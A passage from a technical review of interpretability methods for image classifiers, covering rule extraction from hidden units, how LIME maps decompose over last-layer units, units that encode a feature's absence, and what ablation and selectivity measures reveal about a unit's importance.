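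ExplaiNN begins at the output, so $X$ is usually a set of class labels and $Y$ a set of neurons in the previous layer. The rule "husky → neurons 3 and 8" means that those neurons are typically active when the class is husky. Such a rule is the reverse of an ERIC rule and can't be used directly to predict the class, since the same neurons may also be active for other dogs.

Millions of such rules hold in any large network. To choose among them, ExplaiNN uses the minimum description length principle, according to which the best set of rules $M$ is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data $D$:

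$$M^{*}=\arg\min_{M}\ \big(L(M)+L(D\mid M)\big).$$

$L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the rules, and $L(D\mid M)$ is the number needed to write down all the activations with the help of the rules. Consider 800 photographs, 400 of them huskies, and a neuron that is active on 360 of the huskies and on nothing else. Without a rule, specifying which 360 of the 800 photographs activate the neuron takes $\log_2\binom{800}{360}\approx 789$ bits. With the rule "husky → neuron", it is enough to specify which 360 of the 400 huskies activate it, which takes $\log_2\binom{400}{360}\approx 184$ bits. The rule saves about 605 bits, far more than the number needed to write it down. A rule for a neuron that was active on half of all photographs regardless of class would save nothing, so ExplaiNN would leave it out.

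Activations are noisy and a photograph has only one label, so rules that require every member of $X$ and $Y$ would rarely hold. ExplaiNN therefore also chooses how many members of $X$ must be present for a rule to apply, and how many of $Y$ for it to hold. If $X$ is a set of breeds and one member is enough, the rule applies to any of them.

Fischer and colleagues first planted known rules in artificial data, and ExplaiNN recovered them with few errors even under heavy noise. They then ran it on VGG-S, an ImageNet network that ends in several fully connected layers. One rule links seven dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons. A feature visualisation of all five together shows the characteristic face of these breeds, while visualisations of the individual neurons show little that is recognisable. Other rules separate Siberian huskies from malamutes. Some neurons are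 linked to both breeds, some only to huskies (a sharper head and more pointed ears) and some only to malamutes (fluffier fur). These descriptions are people's interpretations of synthetic images, so they share the weaknesses of such images.

The intervention test doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. For each class, Fischer and colleagues zeroed the weights connecting the neurons in its rules to the class's output. Accuracy on the class dropped, in most cases to zero, and by far more than when they removed the same number of random weights. The network then often predicted a closely related class, such as "spotted salamander" for a fire salamander. However, random weights are a fairly easy comparison. Removing the largest weights into each class would probably also have reduced accuracy greatly, without requiring any rules.

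ExplaiNN produced between a few hundred and 3,000 rules, depending on the network and layer. Older mining methods return millions, but no one would read even ExplaiNN's list from start to finish. It is more useful as an index of which neurons to look at together.

### Where short rules stop working

An ordinary "and" rule fits a neuron badly, because a neuron adds up its inputs and many different combinations can push the sum over a threshold. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use M-of-N rules, which hold when at least $M$ of $N$ conditions hold. The rule

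$$H \leftarrow 2\text{-of-}\{\text{red patch},\ \text{curved bill},\ \neg\,\text{webbed feet}\}$$

is true if a bird has a red patch and a curved bill, or either of these and no webbed feet. Such a rule is itself a simple neuron whose inputs all have equal weight.

To explain a neuron, the method turns each of its inputs into a condition by choosing a threshold, adds "not" where the connecting weight is negative, and sorts the conditions by the size of the weight. It then tries every $M$ for the first condition, the first two, the first three and so on, and keeps the rule with the lowest loss

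$$L(R)=E(R)+\beta\,C(R).$$

Here $E(R)$ is how often the rule and the neuron disagree. The complexity $C(R)$ reflects the rule's length when written with only "and" and "or", on a scale from 0 to 1. In this form, a 3-of-4 rule has 4 alternatives of three conditions each, while a 5-of-13 rule has 1,287 alternatives of five. The constant $\beta$ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter rule. For one first-layer neuron, the 5-of-13 rule was the most accurate, the 3-of-4 rule made about 1.7 times as many errors, and a single condition made about five times as many.

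Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied this to each layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits. To keep errors from building up, they gave each layer's rules the network's true values from the layer before. They still often found no rule for the internal layers that was both short and accurate, and in some layers errors remained however complex the rules were. The layer of 128 units just before the output had the worst results. They suspect that many of its inputs have too little effect individually to be included in a rule but have a considerable effect together. They conclude that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. The evidence is tentative, since the search covers only M-of-N rules in one fixed order, but it is consistent with ERIC's loss of accuracy when its rules spanned several layers.

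The output layer was much easier to describe with rules. With a mild penalty on complexity, rules for the digit network matched its output units 98.7% of the time, with an average complexity of only 0.06. But each output unit stands for one of ten digits, so a rule that always returned "no" would match it about 90% of the time. Errors of 1.3% in each of ten units could also affect up to 13% of the images. When Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained the earlier layers to reconstruct images instead of classifying them, they found no accurate rules for the output layer.

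Work on larger networks also suggests that a few last-layer units can determine a decision. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) ranks a photograph's last-layer units by their contribution $w_{c,k}h_k$ to the winning class. It then adds the units' contributions to all the logits, one unit at a time, until the winning class has the highest total. Suppose the strongest unit adds 3 to "flicker" and 4 to a rival species, and the next adds 2 to "flicker" and nothing to the rival. The rival leads 4 to 3 after one unit, but "flicker" leads 5 to 4 after two, so the explanation consists of those two units.

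On ImageNet, the median explanation had one unit for ResNet-50 and three for a vision transformer. These numbers are small partly because the ranking starts with the units that most favour the winning class and leaves out those that count against it. The selected units are enough for the decision, but the network might reach the same decision without them.

Geng and colleagues also turn each selected unit into an on/off condition, with a separate threshold for each class. They found that a unit can often be on without being needed for the explanation. In one class, a unit of the vision transformer was on in 78.1% of photographs but part of the explanation in only 10.0%. A rule that only lists active units would greatly overstate this unit's importance.

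### Rules that begin with a region

The rules described so far don't record where in the picture a pattern occurs. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, start with the location by applying Grad-CAM, a white-box method that uses gradients to map the regions important to a class, and cutting out the patches with the highest scores. For each patch, they list the predicted class and the channels of the last convolutional layer that are most active within the patch. They then analyse these lists with the methods that shops use to find products people buy together.

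The score of a rule such as "channels 92, 274 and 288 → Siberian husky" is its support multiplied by its confidence. Support is the share of patches that contain all these items, and confidence is the share of patches with these three channels that belong to huskies. The ten highest-scoring rules represent the class. Some groups of channels recur across similar classes, and others across very different ones. One group mostly picks out fish but also appears in patches of ambulances.

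To test the rules, Meynen and colleagues set the channels in each class's rules to zero and measured accuracy on that class. Removing about ten channels lowered VGG16's average accuracy from 71.6% to 45.7%, while removing ten random channels left it at 71.4%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less, from 76.1% to 68.6%, presumably because it has four times as many channels in that layer and the remaining ones can compensate. An earlier method that doesn't use patches lowered VGG16's accuracy to 50.5% by removing only 5.4 channels on average, a larger drop per channel. Starting from a region shows where a group of channels finds its pattern, but this test provides no evidence that it finds more important channels. Any error in the Grad-CAM map also carries over into the rules.

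Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, include location in the rules. A first network learns to predict the class from a patch of 7 × 7 or 8 × 8 pixels and its position. A second network receives the whole image and all these predictions. The conditions in the rules are thresholds on a patch's class probability or on single pixel values, for example "the patch at this position has at least a 68% probability of being part of a 0". The method requires a specially built model, so it can't explain a network that someone else has already trained. On CIFAR-10, this model's accuracy was 92.7%, slightly below the 92.9% of an ordinary VGG16.

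Negated conditions are easy to interpret in the rules for digits. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like a 9. An 8 would also satisfy all three, so the rule adds a patch near the bottom, where the probability of an 8 must be low. Rules for photographs are harder to interpret. One rule for trucks refers to the probability of "frog" at the front of the truck, probably because of the colours there.

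| Images | Rules | Conditions per rule | Training images covered per rule | Fidelity | Test images with no matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,825 | 3.2 | 473 | 99.1% | 2.1% |
| Faces, happy or not | 7,277 | 3.8 | 23 | 91.5% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 22,233 | 4.0 | 6 | 76.6% | 24.4% |

The fidelity figures need correcting because Boutay and colleagues count the rules as agreeing with the model on images where no rule applies. Without those images, fidelity on CIFAR-10 drops to about 69%. With six training images per rule, the CIFAR-10 rules are also close to a list of individual cases. A list with one rule for each training image would match the model perfectly on those images but explain almost nothing.

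### How much fidelity does a short rule set cost?

Within one method, longer rules generally give higher fidelity, but a better method can produce rules that are both shorter and more faithful. Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC's published results on scenes and traffic signs, using VGG16 throughout. They also retrained the network with Elite BackProp, which allows only a few channels to respond strongly to each class, and extracted rules again.

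| Classes | ERIC: fidelity | ERIC: conditions | NeSyFOLD: fidelity | NeSyFOLD: conditions | After sparse training: fidelity | After sparse training: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 89% | 52 | 93% | 28 | 93% | 12 |
| 3 kinds of room | 82% | 118 | 85% | 49 | 87% | 16 |
| 5 kinds of room | 65% | 171 | 67% | 131 | 70% | 30 |
| 10 kinds of room | 39% | 208 | 46% | 131 | 49% | 65 |
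| 43 traffic signs | 73% | 626 | 75% | 418 | 85% | 99 |

For rooms, fidelity falls steeply as classes are added, even though the rules get longer. With ten kinds of room, NeSyFOLD's rules contain 131 conditions but give a different answer from the network on more than half of the photographs, so they can't support claims about how it decides. The rules do much better on 43 kinds of traffic sign, so the number of classes isn't the only cause. The signs have clear edges, and the network classifies 98% of them correctly, compared with 70% for the ten rooms.

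The last two columns show the best balance of fidelity and size, but their rules come from a retrained network. We can't infer anything with certainty from them about the original network, which may spread the same information over many more channels. Retraining therefore helps someone who can choose how to train a classifier, but not an auditor examining a finished network.

Much recent work takes the same approach. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of accuracy to converting channels to on/off values after training, so they train the channels to be sparse for each class. In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) use a tree whose branches each test a weighted sum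 of a few features instead of on/off values. This keeps more information but is harder to put into words.

Rules are also difficult to extract from vision transformers, which lack the separate filters that, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), make convolutional networks suitable for rules. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) add a sparse layer of concepts to the transformer, train it, and use the rules to make the final classification. Their model is more accurate than the standard transformer, but its rules are part of the model and do not explain an existing one.

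Padalkar and colleagues point out that the total size of a rule set matters less to someone checking a single prediction, because they need to read only the rule that applied. But that rule may not be the whole reason for the prediction. NeSyFOLD tries its rules in order and stops at the first that fits, so when the tenth rule classifies a photograph, the explanation also includes why each of the first nine did not fit.

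## If both methods explain the same network, how are their answers related?

A researcher can run LIME on a last-layer hidden unit as easily as on a class score. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) did this with a ResNet-50 in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They showed each unit's readout weight beside a feature visualisation and the superpixels that LIME picked out in the photographs that activate the unit most.

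For a given photograph, LIME's map of a logit is the sum of its maps of all 2,048 units, each multiplied by that unit's readout weight. The logit's map therefore summarizes what the units do, but doesn't show each unit's separate contribution.

### Why the maps of the units add up

Let $v_j[f]$ be the coefficient that LIME gives superpixel $j$ when it explains the function $f$. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, in the limit of many masked copies, this coefficient is linear in $f$. For any two functions $f$ and $g$ and any constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

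$$v_j[\alpha f+\beta g]=\alpha\,v_j[f]+\beta\,v_j[g].$$

A logit is a sum of this kind: the last-layer units $h_k$, weighted by $w_{c,k}$, plus a bias. The bias is the same for every masked copy, so it affects only LIME's constant $v_0$. This leaves

$$v_j[z_c]=\sum_k w_{c,k}\,v_j[h_k].$$

Garreau and Mardaoui don't apply their theorem to hidden units, so this formula is an inference from it, though only one step away.

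The same argument covers several other methods. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats LIME, Shapley values and hiding one region at a time as different weighted sums of a model's outputs on partly masked inputs. Any such sum can be split among the units in the same way.

Integrated gradients have a similar property. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use the chain rule to calculate how much of each pixel's score passes through each unit. Over a whole layer, these amounts add up to the pixel's score, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes. This decomposition works for any layer, while LIME's works only if everything between the units and the logit is linear. This linearity holds for ResNet-50's averaged final channels, but not for its earlier layers.

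### When the sum is exact and when it fails

Garreau and Mardaoui add that linearity is only approximate, because of sampling noise and a small error from the penalty on large coefficients. If a researcher runs LIME separately on each unit, every map has its own random error, and these errors accumulate when the maps are added together.

Using the same masked copies throughout easily avoids this. For a given set of copies, weights and penalty, ridge regression multiplies the list of outputs by a fixed matrix, so the estimated maps add up exactly. This takes little extra computation, because the network already computes all 2,048 units to produce the logit. Each estimated map may still be far from its own limit.

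LIME's settings determine how strongly its penalty on large coefficients affects the explanation. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) ran LIME with a distance measure that reduces a copy's weight much more sharply as superpixels are hidden than the cosine distance described earlier. With 20 superpixels, a half-hidden copy gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so the penalty dominates the fit and pushes the coefficients towards zero. Even with over 2,000 copies, the lists of the top 20 superpixels from different runs had an average overlap of only about 0.4. The penalty matters much less with the cosine distance, which gives half-hidden copies far more weight.

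With the original LIME, the sum also fails for another reason. Ribeiro and colleagues first select a few superpixels with Lasso, and the selection depends on the output being explained, so LIME may keep different superpixels for the logit and for a unit.

The sum also fails for probabilities, which LIME normally explains. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the probability $p_c$ responds to a small change in a pixel or activation $x$. Their result is equivalent to

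$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\Big(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}-\sum_i p_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}\Big).$$

The probability rises only if the class's own logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. For Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single image, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the map of a probability combines all the logit maps by subtracting the other classes' maps from the target's. LIME has no such fixed combination, because the class probabilities change from one masked copy of the image to the next.

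In an example from *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), showing the part of a picture that contains cat features lowers the probability of "dog". A unit that responds to cats can therefore change the map for "dog" even if its readout weight for "dog" is zero.

Using logits also has a problem, because adding the same amount to every logit can change a logit's map without changing any of the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered to add to every logit an amount that depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. This badly distorted Grad-CAM's logit maps, which should have located a soccer ball, but didn't change the network's predictions or the probability maps.

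The difference between two logits avoids both problems. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so any amount added to both logits cancels. It is also linear in the units:

$$v_j[z_a-z_b]=\sum_k (w_{a,k}-w_{b,k})\,v_j[h_k].$$

When a class has one main rival, this is probably the best quantity to use for comparing LIME with hidden units.

### Two networks with the same map

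Suppose LIME divides a photograph of a northern flicker into four superpixels: the head ($A$), the body ($B$), the grass ($C$) and the sky ($D$). Each letter equals 1 if its superpixel is visible and 0 if not. Two networks compute the flicker logit as follows:

$$\text{Network 1:}\quad 2A+2AB+3C \qquad\qquad \text{Network 2:}\quad 3A+B+3C$$

Each term is the activation of one last-layer unit multiplied by its readout weight. Network 1 has a unit for the head, a unit that responds only to the head and body together, and a unit for grass. Network 2 has separate units for the head, the body and the grass.

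If every masked copy has equal weight, a superpixel's coefficient is the average effect of making it visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that this average is the Banzhaf value from game theory. The unit for head and body together gives each a coefficient of 1/2, as does a shape detector whose shape covers two superpixels.

| Function that LIME explains | Readout weight | Head | Body | Grass | Sky |
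|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, head unit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 1, head-and-body unit | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 1, grass unit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 1, logit | | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Network 2, head unit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2, body unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network 2, grass unit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Network 2, logit | | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The maps of the two logits are identical, and both networks give the full photograph a logit of 7. But hiding only the body lowers the logit to 5 in Network 1 and to 6 in Network 2. If another species had a constant logit of 5.5, hiding the body would change Network 1's answer but not Network 2's.

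LIME's quality of fit is only a weak warning of errors in its weighted sum. The sum explains 100% of the variance in Network 2's outputs and 95% in Network 1's. Most users would be satisfied with 95%, even though the sum for Network 1 is wrong by 0.5 on every copy.

Shapley values don't help here, because they also split the joint term equally and give 3, 1, 3 and 0 for both networks. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested a range of methods on artificial data whose classes follow from AND and OR rules. None of the methods captured all the necessary information in every scenario. They argue that one score per input loses information about how inputs interact, and recommend also scoring pairs. In the flicker example, the pair of head and body would score 2 in Network 1 and 0 in Network 2. But a photograph with 60 superpixels has 1,770 pairs, which is too many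 to show on a map.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result. Without strong extra assumptions, people who use Shapley values or integrated gradients to predict how a model would behave on a changed input are not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The proof covers linear methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a baseline. LIME's scores don't always add up this way, as the shape detectors showed, so the theorem doesn't apply to LIME directly, but the two flicker networks show that it has a similar weakness.

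The map also can't show whether the grass unit responds to green or to the texture of the blades, although the difference would matter on a photograph of a brown lawn.

### Evidence that cancels

Now suppose either network has two more units. One responds to blue and has a readout weight of +4, and the other responds to cloud texture and has a weight of −4. Both have an activation of 1 when the sky is visible and 0 when it is not. The sky's coefficient is 4 − 4 = 0, so the map looks the same as before. But ablating the blue unit lowers the logit from 7 to 3, and ablating the cloud unit raises it to 11.

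LIME's zero is correct in the sense that hiding the whole sky has no effect. But the network does respond to the sky, since the same bird would get a logit of 11 against a cloudless blue sky and 3 against a grey, cloudy one.

The zero coefficient also depends on what LIME puts in place of the sky. By default, LIME replaces a region with its mean colour, so a blue sky becomes a flat blue patch. The blue unit would then stay on in every copy and add only to the constant, while the cloud unit would still turn off when the sky is replaced. LIME would therefore give the sky a coefficient of −4 instead of 0.

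One can therefore calculate LIME's logit map from the units, but not the other way round. A photograph with 60 superpixels has 60 coefficients for the logit and 122,880 for the units of ResNet-50's last layer. Lin and colleagues point out that methods that remove parts of the input give the same map for any two models that compute the same function. If someone rotated a layer's channels, as Bau and colleagues did, and the next layer undid the rotation, every LIME map of a class would stay the same, but the channels would match far fewer concepts.

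### What a list of units lacks

A table of unit labels and readout weights is the same for every photograph, so explaining a particular prediction also requires the units' activations. Even activations can mislead when read alone. Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated influential channels of an Inception network on 100 ImageNet photographs and found that a channel's activation had a correlation of only 0.07 with the resulting drop in the top class's logit. One reason is that activations in such a network are never negative, while a unit's influence on a class can be. In the last layer, multiplying the activation by the readout weight accounts for the sign of this influence.

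These products still don't show what would happen if a region were hidden. In Network 1, the head unit contributes 2 to the logit, but hiding the head lowers the logit by 4, because the head-and-body unit turns off as well. To measure this drop, a researcher has to hide the head and run the network again, as LIME does.

A short list of units can also leave out most of what matters to the classification. Wong and colleagues kept only the ten units with the largest readout weights for each ImageNet class, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 74% to 58%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 55%, so neither group is a good substitute for the whole layer. They then trained a new output layer that uses only a few of the units for each class. Accuracy was 72% with all the units this layer uses, 70% with only the top ten for each class, and 11% without those ten. A short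 list describes the retrained network much better, but that is a different network from the original.

### Features that count by being absent

LIME can only hide what a photograph contains. Suppose the flicker logit includes a unit for webbed feet with a readout weight of −5. A flicker doesn't have webbed feet, so the unit has an activation of 0 in every masked copy and adds nothing to the map. The network could instead have a unit that is active *unless* it detects webbed feet. This unit would have the same value in every copy, so its whole contribution would go into LIME's constant, which the map doesn't show. In both cases the absence of webbed feet favours "flicker", but LIME can't assign this effect to any superpixel. The same applies to "not grass" in the rule "crowd and not grass, therefore street".

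A list of readout weights includes the −5 weight regardless of what is in the photograph. The unit that responds to a feature's absence is harder to recognise, because the photographs that activate it most don't contain that feature.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studied such units systematically. By its definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept, and some other input that keeps its activation up when the concept is missing.

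They first showed that a small network learns this by itself. They trained it to tell images with a green pixel from images without one. All the images also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" learned positive weights for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Integrated gradients and the most activating patches both highlighted only the red and blue pixels, although these don't distinguish the classes. Hesse and colleagues found the same problem in a hand-built motion detector that responds to movement to the right unless there is also movement to the left.

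For networks trained on ImageNet, researchers took the 100 photographs that most activate each channel of the last layer and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| From the channel's most activating patches | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| From the channel's least activating patches | 0.94 | 0.03 |

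In ResNet-50, a patch that covers less than 5% of the picture removes most of the activation, while a random patch of the same size has little effect. The suppression was statistically significant for 2,036 of the 2,048 channels, though this count doesn't measure how strong it was in each one. The measurements also come from just before the network adds the previous block's output, so they aren't quite the values that enter the logit.

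Hesse and colleagues also tested the logical formulas of Mu and Andreas, some of which contain NOT. Patches showing the negated concept lowered activation no more than random patches did. In those formulas, NOT means that a unit's active regions don't overlap with a concept, which doesn't imply that the concept suppresses the unit.

To see whether absences affect decisions, they found the most important last-layer channel for each correctly classified photograph and pasted eight of the patches that activate it least near the photograph's border. ResNet-50 changed its answer on 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one class's channel may also show an object of another class. When they prevented any unit's activation from rising, the rates were 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Most of the changes in the first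 test therefore seem to come from added evidence for other classes, though suppression alone has a modest effect.

Their last experiment shows why this matters for correcting a classifier. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if the patch appears in the attribution map for the correct class, here "benign". But the network can still use the absence of a patch as evidence for "malignant". Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalised the network if the patch appeared in the "malignant" map of the same benign photographs.

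| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty on the "benign" map | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty on both maps | 81% | 59% |

A network trained on photographs without patches also reached 81%, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. But the method seems to have removed only part of it, since the best network still recognised just 43% of the malignant lesions that had a patch (last column). Hesse and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by its results on photographs without patches, which makes the match at 81% less surprising.

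Hesse and colleagues used integrated gradients, but the same idea should work for LIME. To find out whether webbed feet lower a network's "flicker" logit, one can run LIME on that logit for a photograph of a duck and check whether the feet get a negative coefficient. ImageNet has 999 other classes, though, so it is hard to know which photographs to try. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the patches that activate an important channel least and explaining only the photographs they come from. In ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178 on photographs chosen this way and 112 on random ones.

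## Does a unit with a clear meaning matter to the prediction?

A label such as "snow" can accurately describe a hidden unit that the classifier hardly uses. Three facts about a unit are easy to confuse. A unit *responds* to a concept if some images containing the concept activate it strongly. It is *selective* for the concept if other images activate it much less. The classifier's output *depends* on the unit if changing the unit's activation would change the output. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are evidence only that it responds to the concept. Researchers have to look at the rest of the dataset to establish selectivity, and they have to change the unit's activation to establish dependence.

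### A butterfly unit that misses most butterflies

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured the selectivity of 5,210 hidden units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. One unit looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Monarchs make up 59 of the 60 photographs that activate it most, and an earlier study had required only 75% for an "object detector". The unit also scores 0.92 on a common index of class selectivity,

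$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}},$$

where $\mu_A$ is the unit's mean activation on class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ is its mean on all other images. A score of 0.92 means that the unit is 24 times as active on the average monarch as on the average other photograph.

But those 60 photographs include fewer than 5% of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs, and 72 monarchs don't activate the unit at all. A lower threshold includes more monarchs but also more photographs of other things. At the threshold that best balances the two, over 99% of the photographs that pass don't show monarchs.

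As with the "buffet" unit, this figure mostly reflects how rare the concept is, since only about one photograph in 580 shows a monarch. At the same threshold, the unit's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on monarchs and its accuracy on other images) is 91%. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) call a unit with a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on aeroplanes an "airplane" detector. Gale and colleagues conclude that hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they acknowledge that where to draw the line is a matter of terminology. Whether or not the butterfly unit is called a detector, its inactivity is poor evidence that a photograph contains no butterfly.

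### What ablation measures

The usual way to test whether a prediction depends on a unit is ablation, which sets the unit's activation to zero or another fixed value. The choice of value affects the result. In the last layer, replacing the activation $h_k$ with a constant $r$ lowers the logit of class $c$ by $w_{c,k}(h_k-r)$. Suppose a unit has a readout weight of 0.5 and an activation of 10 on the tenth of photographs that contain its pattern and 0 on the rest. Setting the activation to zero lowers the logit by 5 on photographs with the pattern and doesn't change it on the rest. Setting it to its mean, which is 1, lowers the logit by 4.5 on photographs with the pattern and raises it by 0.5 on the rest.

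For a unit that varies only between 8 and 10, zero is a worse replacement value than the mean. Setting the unit to zero lowers the logit of every photograph by at least 4, and most of that drop is the same whatever the picture shows. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that the mean did more damage than zero in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, so they used zero in their other experiments.

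Ablating one unit can also make it look less important than it is, because other units may supply the same evidence. Suppose two units each add 3 to the "bedroom" logit when a bed is visible, and "bedroom" leads the next class by 4. Ablating either unit leaves a lead of 1, so the label stays the same, but ablating both puts "bedroom" 2 behind and changes the label. Researchers therefore also ablate units in groups.

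In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. They chose five neurons whose activations helped to predict whether an answer would be correct. Ablating any one of them did not change accuracy on 200 questions, but ablating all five together lowered it by 2 percentage points, or four questions. In PaliGemma, another such model, ablating a random 1,000 of the 2,048 neurons in a layer lowered accuracy on 100 questions by one percentage point. The samples are small, but a researcher who tested the five LLaVA neurons only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

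### Overall accuracy can hide the damage

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They then ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's class selectivity with the resulting drop in the network's performance on the whole test set.

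In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so selective channels tended to matter less. This came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, ablating highly selective channels was no more harmful than ablating others. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or the images that activate a unit most, may be misleading.

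They also point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit that responds only to snow would be active for ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity could be modest even though its meaning is clear.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy in each class. For example, they ablated a unit that responds to beds, in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points.

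For more than half of the units in this network's last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Almost any change would look harmful if judged by the worst-hit of 365 classes, so this result needs a comparison. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and ablated the resulting mixtures of units. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they ablated real units.

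Their results agree with those of Morcos and colleagues on overall accuracy, which fell less when the more selective units were removed. However, removing these units caused a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class. Both findings can hold if a selective unit is important to a few classes and irrelevant to the rest.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class ablating a unit would hurt most, using only how well the unit matched each of about 1,200 labelled concepts. On networks not used to fit the predictor, it was right 39% of the time, far above chance with 365 classes. A unit's label is therefore a real but imperfect clue to its use.

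### How few units does one class need?

Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in a VGG16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much accuracy on training photographs fell when each was ablated alone. They then ablated units in groups and measured accuracy on other photographs. The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

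| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column shows balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for a network that never predicted "ski resort". If the network rarely mislabels other scenes as ski resorts, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Yet overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points. The pattern was similar across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

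Bau and colleagues chose the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on ski resorts, so these units were bound to matter. It is more informative that so few units had a large effect, and that the labels of the top four make sense for a ski resort. More generally, units important to many classes matched labelled concepts more closely than units important to one class or none. An explanation that lists only the clearly labelled units could therefore omit some that matter to just one class.

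An experiment on adversarial attacks supports the same conclusion without ablation. Bau and colleagues imperceptibly changed the pixels of a ski-resort photograph until the network classified it as a bedroom. This reduced the activation of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and increased the activation of units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the false one.

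In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't show whether a network has to develop selective units, because it tests only a finished network. They instead penalised class selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises their result as showing that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity does matter in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Someone explaining an existing classifier still needs to know what that classifier uses, even if another classifier could work without it.

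### Units with several meanings

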